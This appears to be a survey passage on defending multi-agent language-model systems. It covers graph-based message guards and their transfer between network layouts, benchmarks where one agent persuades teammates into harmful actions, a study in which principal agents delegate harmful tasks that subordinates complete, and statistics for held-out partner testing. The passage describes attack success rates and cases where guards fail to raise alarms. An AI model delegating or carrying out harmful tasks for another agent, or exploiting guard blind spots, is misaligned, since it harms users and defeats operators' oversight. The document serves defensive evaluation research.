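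Miao and colleagues also ran both guards on conversations without attacks to check whether they harmed normal performance. BlindGuard changed accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points. The test used multiple-choice questions that an agent can often answer alone, so losing contact with teammates may not have mattered much. Isolating the hub would probably make a task impossible if each agent held part of the information.

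### Checking a message before delivery

Both guards act after a suspicious agent has written something, which its neighbours may already have read. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a message's effect before delivering it. It adds the message to the recipient's vector and uses a graph neural network to simulate how the change would spread. A decoder trained on normal conversations then tries to reconstruct the resulting states. Large reconstruction errors suggest that the message would push the system into an unusual state.

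The alarm threshold is

τ = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

where MAD is the median distance of normal errors from their median. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five normal errors are 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 5.0. The median is 1.3, the MAD is 0.1 and the threshold is 1.74. A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean would be about 6.5, because the single large error inflates both quantities.

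Simulating the whole network is useful because small local changes can add up. In a pilot with six agents, a tool attack changed no individual agent's state by more than 3% but changed the combined state by 51.78%.

When SAIGuard raises an alarm, it blocks a hostile message from outside the system or asks an honest sender to rewrite a message that was altered on the way, rather than isolating an agent. Averaged over four kinds of attack and four topologies, the attack success rate was 34.62% without a defence, 17.36% with G-Safeguard, 20.29% with BlindGuard and 5.37% with SAIGuard. Task accuracy was also highest with SAIGuard (89.83%, compared with 79.52% for G-Safeguard). SAIGuard's average attack success rate varied little by topology, from 4.60% in stars to 6.64% in random networks.

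Part of this lead comes from SAIGuard's ability, in the experiments, to replace a malicious prompt with a harmless one before the agent acted on it. The other guards could only isolate the agent afterwards. An operator can replace prompts for its own agents, but not for a hostile partner run by another company. Asking such a partner to rewrite its message would not help either, but blocking the message would still work if the guard recognised it.

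Shi and colleagues also report good results with up to 80 agents. As with AdvEvo-MARL, they do not test a guard trained in one layout on the others.

### Whether a guard transfers between deployments

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety*, dispute that a guard trained once will work elsewhere. They trained G-Safeguard on artificial tool attacks, following its published recipe, and tested it on Agent-SafetyBench, where agents sometimes behave unsafely without a planted attacker. The AUC was 51%, close to chance. When they retrained the same architecture on conversations from that benchmark, the AUC was 70%.

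Retraining needs examples from each deployment, which companies may not want to share because they contain private prompts and tool results. Yu and colleagues' guard, FGLGuard, uses federated learning. Each company trains a copy of the guard on its own data and sends only the updated weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result. The companies also choose the alarm threshold together, subject to a limit on false alarms. In simulations with four companies, FGLGuard scored 72.6% on Agent-SafetyBench, slightly above a version of G-Safeguard trained on all four companies' pooled data.

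Yu and colleagues also trained a guard in one topology and tested it in another, a kind of experiment that is missing for trained agents. The table shows AUC ranges, where "regular" means a chain, tree or star.

| Trained in | Tested in | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A regular topology | The same topology | 86.0–88.0% |
| A regular topology | Another regular topology | Above 84.7% |
| Random networks | A regular topology | 80.4–84.9% |
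| Random networks | Random networks | 70.4% |
| A regular topology | Random networks | 55.9–59.6% |

Training on one regular layout transferred to other regular layouts with almost no loss, but on random networks it did 11 to 15 points worse than training on random networks. Random networks are therefore the safer choice for training when the operator doesn't know the future layout.

Yu and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the content of the messages rather than the shape of the graph. The good transfer between chains, trees and stars supports this, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes, because a new topology also changes what agents read and therefore what they write. The random networks in the experiment were also sparse, which can leave the agent that gives the final answer with no incoming messages. Keeping the same messages and changing only the links given to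 the guard would show how much the shape matters.

These results conflict less with G-Safeguard's than they first appear to. Wang and colleagues changed the number of agents but kept the same kinds of planted attack, while Yu and colleagues changed the kind of unsafe behaviour. A graph guard can probably transfer to a larger or differently arranged system, as long as the unsafe messages still resemble those it was trained on. Miao and colleagues' test with a new attack also suggests this.

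The alarm threshold can also fail to transfer. On AgentDojo, a guard trained on another domain had a threshold so high that it never raised an alarm, while FGLGuard trained on AgentDojo conversations reduced the attack success rate from 40.1% to 23.0%. BlindGuard had the opposite problem in Yu and colleagues' tests, where it blocked 12% to 30% of harmless traffic with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

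### Moving a guard or moving a trained agent

A guard is much easier to adapt than a trained agent. FGLGuard has about 0.5 million parameters and checks a message in roughly 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so an operator could retrain it for each deployment. Retraining a 7-billion-parameter agent for every new layout would cost far more. An operator can also correct a guard's threshold using only harmless conversations, whereas a trained agent has no single setting to adjust.

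However, a graph guard needs messages from the whole network. This is feasible within one company, but when agents from several companies work together, each company may have access only to the messages its own agents send and receive. Federated training does not solve this, because it shares what the guards have learned, not the messages they need during use. A trained agent needs only its own input, and its defence is deployed with its weights.

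The guard receives the links as part of its input, so a new topology changes that input directly. A new topology affects the agent only through the text it receives: how many messages there are, who has reworded them and whether they agree. Training a defender with varying numbers of senders and relays would cover many of these differences without training on every possible network.

The inspector and AdvEvo-MARL could work together, since each reduced ASR in all three layouts, but Pan and colleagues compared them only as alternatives. Complete networks would be the best place to test the combination, because contagion remained high there with either defence alone.

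## Testing with partners held out of training

A held-out partner test measures how often a trained defender fails when paired with models that were not used in its training. The defender's weights stay fixed while the partners change. Many multi-agent safety tests instead run every agent on the same model, which is simpler but can hide how much the result depends on which models are paired.

### When every agent runs on the same model

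*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) introduces BAD-ACTS, a benchmark of 238 harmful actions in five multi-agent systems, such as a travel planner and a small software company. One agent is instructed to persuade a teammate to take the harmful action while keeping up its normal role. Each agent takes a turn as the attacker, and the attack counts as a success if any of them brings about the action. The success rate ranged from 40.1% for Qwen3 to 81.7% for Llama-70B.

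The attacker always uses the same model as its teammates, so its skill changes along with theirs. Nöther and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but a more capable model may also be a more persuasive attacker. A second test appends a fixed instruction to the user's request, and its success rate rose from 52.0% on Llama-8B to 64.1% on Llama-70B. Because the instruction is fixed, the attacker's skill can't explain that rise, so the larger Llama model does seem to be more vulnerable.

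Qwen3's results suggest the opposite. In the personal assistant system, Qwen3 attackers succeeded with 20.4% of the harmful actions, while the fixed instruction succeeded with 46.9%. Agents may be more likely to obey text in a user's request, but the 20.4% could also be low because the attacker was weak. A test with attackers from another model family would help distinguish these explanations.

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies a different arrangement, in which no agent has instructions to attack. A principal agent receives a harmful task and can delegate it to a subordinate, which sees only the principal's instruction. Both agents normally use the same model. The table shows the percentage of 49 harmful tasks that GPT-4o judged each model to have carried out in full.

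| Model | Alone | As principal and subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5 | 22.4 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5 | 28.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4 | 4.1 |

The principal's prompt also pressured it to finish the task, so delegation does not explain all of the increase. Removing that pressure lowered DeepSeek's rate to 46.9%, erasing about two-thirds of its increase, but did not lower GPT-5's rate.

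Testing a model only with a copy of itself also hides which agent is preventing harm. When the subordinate had tools, Claude as principal delegated 67.3% of the tasks, and Claude as subordinate refused nearly all of them. The judge considered the principal's instructions free of harmful intent, but this is limited reassurance because such instructions can still lead to harmful work. In tasks without tools, GPT-5 as principal passed on harmful intent only 2.0% of the time, yet its subordinate still completed 36.7% of the tasks. A Claude principal with a more compliant subordinate could therefore be much less safe than two copies of Claude.

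Ying and colleagues mention one result that seems to come from a mixed pair of models. GPT-5 fully carried out 30 tasks (61.2%) as the subordinate of "a more permissive principal", compared with 18 under a GPT-5 principal. They do not name the other model or include the run in their results tables, so the figure is a reason to test mixed pairs but not a reliable estimate of their effect. Testing six models only with themselves covers six of the 36 possible ordered pairs.

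### What mixed groups reveal

Studies of cooperation have tested mixed groups much more thoroughly. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, all players lose their remaining units with a probability stated in advance. To split the target equally, each player would contribute 2 units per round.

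Groups that mixed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the target in 149 of 150 games (99%), but groups that mixed Gemini with Qwen3-235B reached it in 13 of 150 (9%). These totals combine three risk levels and every split of the six seats. The next table shows how often groups reached the target with and without Qwen.

| Model | Six copies | Five copies and one Qwen | All mixtures with Qwen |
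|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 30% | 10% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% | 93% |

Claude and Gemini both have perfect same-model scores, so those scores don't predict how differently the two models do with Qwen. They differ because Gemini nearly always contributes exactly 2 units per round, while Claude tends to contribute slightly more than its share. Qwen usually contributes 2 units per round until the last round, when it contributes nothing. Five Gemini players then contribute 100 units and Qwen 18, which leaves the pool 2 units short. With Claude, the extra contributions cover the shortfall.

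Qwen's behavior also depends on the prompt. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average payment rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units and its groups reached the target. A held-out partner is therefore a model together with its prompt, and a report should give both.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in every match-up across four games in which each player gains by leaving cooperation to the others. Each two-player game had 36 ordered pairs and the three-player game had 216 ordered trios, with three repeats of each. The study also added rules meant to encourage cooperation, such as letting players delegate to a mediator that plays for them. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

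| Rule | All models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 (GPT-4o) | 0.14 (GPT-5.2) |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.50 (GPT-4o) | 0.65 (Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning) |
| Changing partners, with their recent history | 0.32 | 0.20 (Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning) | 0.40 (Qwen3-30B) |
| Changing partners, with a fuller history | 0.23 | 0.09 (Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning) | 0.32 (Qwen3-30B) |
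| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 (GPT-4o) | 0.87 (Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning) |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 0.45 (GPT-4o) | 1.14 (Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning) |

Cooperation fell by almost half or more when partners changed between rounds. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the highest score with a constant partner and the lowest with changing partners. The standard errors are large enough to make the ranking of models uncertain, but scores clearly depend on whether partners change as well as on the model.

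They also depend on how common each partner is. With contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and Qwen3-30B 0.78 when all six models were equally common. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which successful models became more common. Against the final population, Claude scored 0.80 and Qwen 0.71, because the models that had exploited Claude's generosity had become rarer. The average in a held-out test depends on the choice of partners, so a report should include the results for each partner.

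Group size can also affect results. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies as code, half of the strategies under selfish instructions and half under instructions to help the group. They then simulated 512 users who copied whichever combination of model and instructions earned more. In a game about contributing to a public good, welfare ended at 65% of the possible range with groups of four and 4% with groups of 64. In a game about sharing a limited resource, the corresponding figures were 91% and 15%. A test with only a few partners could easily miss such a drop.

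None of these games measures harmful outputs or includes an attacker, so their figures can't show how large a safety gap is. The collective-risk game also exaggerates small differences, because a pool 2 units short counts as a complete failure. Still, the games are good evidence that same-model results can't substitute for mixed-model results. They are most relevant to harms that several agents cause together, such as overloading a shared service, and least relevant to harms that one agent can cause alone, such as leaking a password.

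### The test as a procedure

A developer could run a held-out partner test as follows:

1. List every model that influenced training, including attackers, teammates, judges and the writers of training examples.
2. Group the models by pretraining lineage and choose test partners from families that are not on the list.
3. Measure how often each attacker succeeds against the untrained defender.
4. Test the untrained and trained defenders with every partner, using the same tasks, number of attempts, message format and topology.
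5. Score the results with a judge that played no part in training, and have people check a sample.
6. Repeat the test with harmless partners from the same families.
7. Report the failure rate with the training partner, the average for the held-out partners, the worst rate and the full table.

The first two steps are easy to get wrong. In *AgentSafeEvo*, the attacker, defender and judge are all Qwen models, so a newer Qwen would not count as a held-out partner. Gemini would not fully qualify either, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 10,000 adversarial tasks for the attacker's first stage of training. It can also be hard to tell a model's origin from its name, since some small DeepSeek models started as Qwen models.

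Testing several defenders that were trained with different partners gives a matrix like the cross-play tables for Hanabi agents. In this invented example, the columns are attackers from four families and the cells are failure rates.

| Defender | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40% | 44% | 38% | 6% |
| Trained with A | 3% | 14% | 11% | 5% |
| Trained with B | 12% | 4% | 10% | 5% |

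The defender trained with A fails 3% of the time with A, 10% on average with the other three partners and 14% with the worst of them. The second trained defender resists B's attacks well, so those attacks are not simply harder for every trained model to withstand.

### Calibrating the attackers

Attacker D seems to be where both trained defenders do well, at 5%. But D succeeded only 6% of the time before training, so it hardly tests them. A more informative figure is the share of successful attacks that training removed:

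protection = 1 − (failure rate after training / failure rate before training)

For the defender trained with A, this is 93% against A, 68% against B, 71% against C and 17% against D. Leaving D out also raises the average failure rate with new attackers from 10% to 12.5%. The developer should set the minimum success rate that attackers must reach against the untrained defender before seeing any results for the trained one. Otherwise the developer would be tempted to drop whichever attacker produces unwelcome results.

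An attacker can fall below the minimum because it refuses to write attacks or because it writes bad ones. Counting refusals separately distinguishes the two cases, and a different prompt may fix the refusals. Pairing each model in BAD-ACTS with the same fixed attacker would calibrate the benchmark in this way and show how the models compare as defenders.

An attacker that passes this check may still be weak against the trained defender, which may have learned to resist the approach that worked before. The developer can test each held-out attacker twice, first on initial contact and again after it has practised on the trained defender with a separate set of tasks. The first result estimates the risk from an unfamiliar agent that attacks without preparation, and the second estimates the risk from someone who targets this defender.

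Scripted partners are a useful addition because they follow the same rules with every model tested. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players who never contributed, which put the target out of reach by about the sixth round. After that point, Qwen and Grok contributed another 12.1 and 11.1 units on average, while the other three models contributed almost nothing. No belief about the other players could justify those contributions, so the mistake was clearly the tested model's own.

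### Judges and harmless partners

When the harm is an action, a fixed rule can be a better judge than a language model. Nöther and colleagues compared both with human labels on 100 runs of BAD-ACTS. Rules that checked the tool calls matched the human labels 98% of the time, compared with 80% for a language model. The language model often interpreted the target action too literally. For example, if the goal was to send a message asking for credit card details, it did not count a message asking for payment information. Fixed rules also have no model family, so they cannot share the defender's blind spots.

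Harmless partners need to resemble the attackers in everything except intent. The defender in *CHASE* refused none of 100 harmless prompts from Stanford Alpaca, but those prompts are ordinary instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how it handles harmless requests that look like attacks. The defender's MT-Bench score also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, a loss of helpfulness that the refusal rate did not show.

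In a multi-agent test, each attacker's family should also supply partners that make legitimate requests in the same format as the attacks. Some of these requests should look suspicious, such as an urgent change to a booking. The developer can then report the share of legitimate requests that the defender completes, next to the failure rate for each family.

### Published tests

Several published experiments carry out part of this procedure. The table lists those that come closest, including some from earlier sections.

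| Experiment | What was new in the test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| *Loyal Agents* | An opponent from another developer | Only one new opponent |
| DACE | An attacker from another training method | One training run per method |
| CoER | GPT-5.4 as the attacker | The tasks changed as well |
| *CHASE* | Five attack methods | Holds out methods, not families |
| Miao and colleagues | Agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tests a guard, not a trained agent |
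| *Learning to Attack and Defend* | Three new defenders | Measures transfer of the attacker |

*Loyal Agents* comes closest to a complete example because it reports leakage before and after training for both the familiar opponent and a new one, so the two improvements can be compared. 86.5% of the improvement carried over to the new opponent, but one new opponent is too few to show whether that figure is typical.

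*CHASE* trained its defender only on the outputs of its own attacker and then tested it against PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, persuasion techniques and translated requests. PAIR's success fell by 20% to 28%, a smaller drop than for single-message attacks, probably because PAIR adapts to refusals and the defender had trained on single messages. This is a fair test of new attack methods, but a defender could pass it and still do badly with a new family of partner models.

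### How many runs a test needs

A defender that never fails in a test may still fail in use. If it gets through n independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model shows no failures in 100 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 3.0%, and for 300 runs it is 1.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no malicious tool calls in the 49 tasks that Ying and colleagues used, so by the same bound its true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

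Comparing two partners takes more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs with each partner. For rates of 5% and 12%, this gives 7.84 × 0.153 / 0.0049 = 245, or about 250 to leave a small margin. The mixed groups in the collective-risk game had ten games for each combination of models, seats and risk, and *CoopEval* had three for each match-up. Both studies therefore rely on totals over many combinations.

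These formulas assume independent runs. If a test repeats 50 tasks five times each, the repeats tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of ρ between repeats of the same task and m repeats, the effective number of runs is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

At ρ = 0.5, the 250 runs provide only as much information as 83 independent runs, so adding new tasks is more useful than repeating old ones. Using the same tasks with every partner also helps, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out of the comparison.

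The number of families matters even more for a claim about untested partners. Suppose a developer draws five families at random and none of them gets past the defender. By the first formula, as many as 45% of all families could still get past it. Thousands of extra runs with the same five families would not lower that figure.

### Choosing a smaller design

A test with ten partners, three message formats and three topologies has 90 combinations. At 250 runs each, these require 22,500 runs, and repeating the test with harmless partners requires another 22,500.

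The cheapest alternative is to change one factor at a time, which takes only 14 combinations. However, it can't detect an interaction, where two changes cause a failure together that neither causes alone. In an invented example, a defender fails 5% of the time in familiar conditions, 5% with a new partner, 5% with a new format and 12% with both. The interaction is

12 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 7 points

Testing one factor at a time would find no problem. Measuring this interaction reliably takes about 400 runs in each of the four conditions, because the estimate combines the uncertainty in all four rates.

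A two-stage test keeps every combination and still saves most of the runs. The first stage gives each of the 90 combinations 50 runs, or 4,500 in total. This is too few to measure a single combination precisely, but the results can be added up in several ways:

| Comparison | Runs for each |
|---|---|
| One format | 1,500 |
| One format with one topology | 500 |
| One partner | 450 |
| One partner with one format | 150 |

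With 500 runs for each pairing of format and topology, the test can detect the 7-point interaction in the example if that interaction is similar for all partners. With 150 runs for each pairing of partner and format, the test can detect an interaction of about 12 points.

The second stage gives 250 new runs to each of the combinations with the most failures. If the developer retests every combination with at least six failures in 50 runs, a combination with a true failure rate of 20% has a 95% chance of being retested, and one with a rate of 12% has a 56% chance. If all 90 combinations had a true rate of 5%, three or four would be retested by chance. Retesting ten combinations brings the total to 7,000 runs, less than a third of the full design.

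The second stage has to discard the first-stage results, because the combination with the worst of many noisy results usually looks worse than it is. Even if all 90 combinations had a true rate of 5%, the highest observed rate would have about a two-in-three chance of being 14% or more.

If each combination takes a lot of work to set up, the developer could test each partner in only three of its nine pairings of format and topology, chosen so that every format and every topology appears once. Rotating the choice between partners covers all nine pairings. This leaves 30 combinations, so the same total of 4,500 runs allows 150 for each. But 60 combinations go untested. If one partner is dangerous only when a relay delivers its message as a tool result, this design has a two-in-three chance of missing it. The two-stage test is therefore better when the worst case matters most and changing the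 scaffold is easy.
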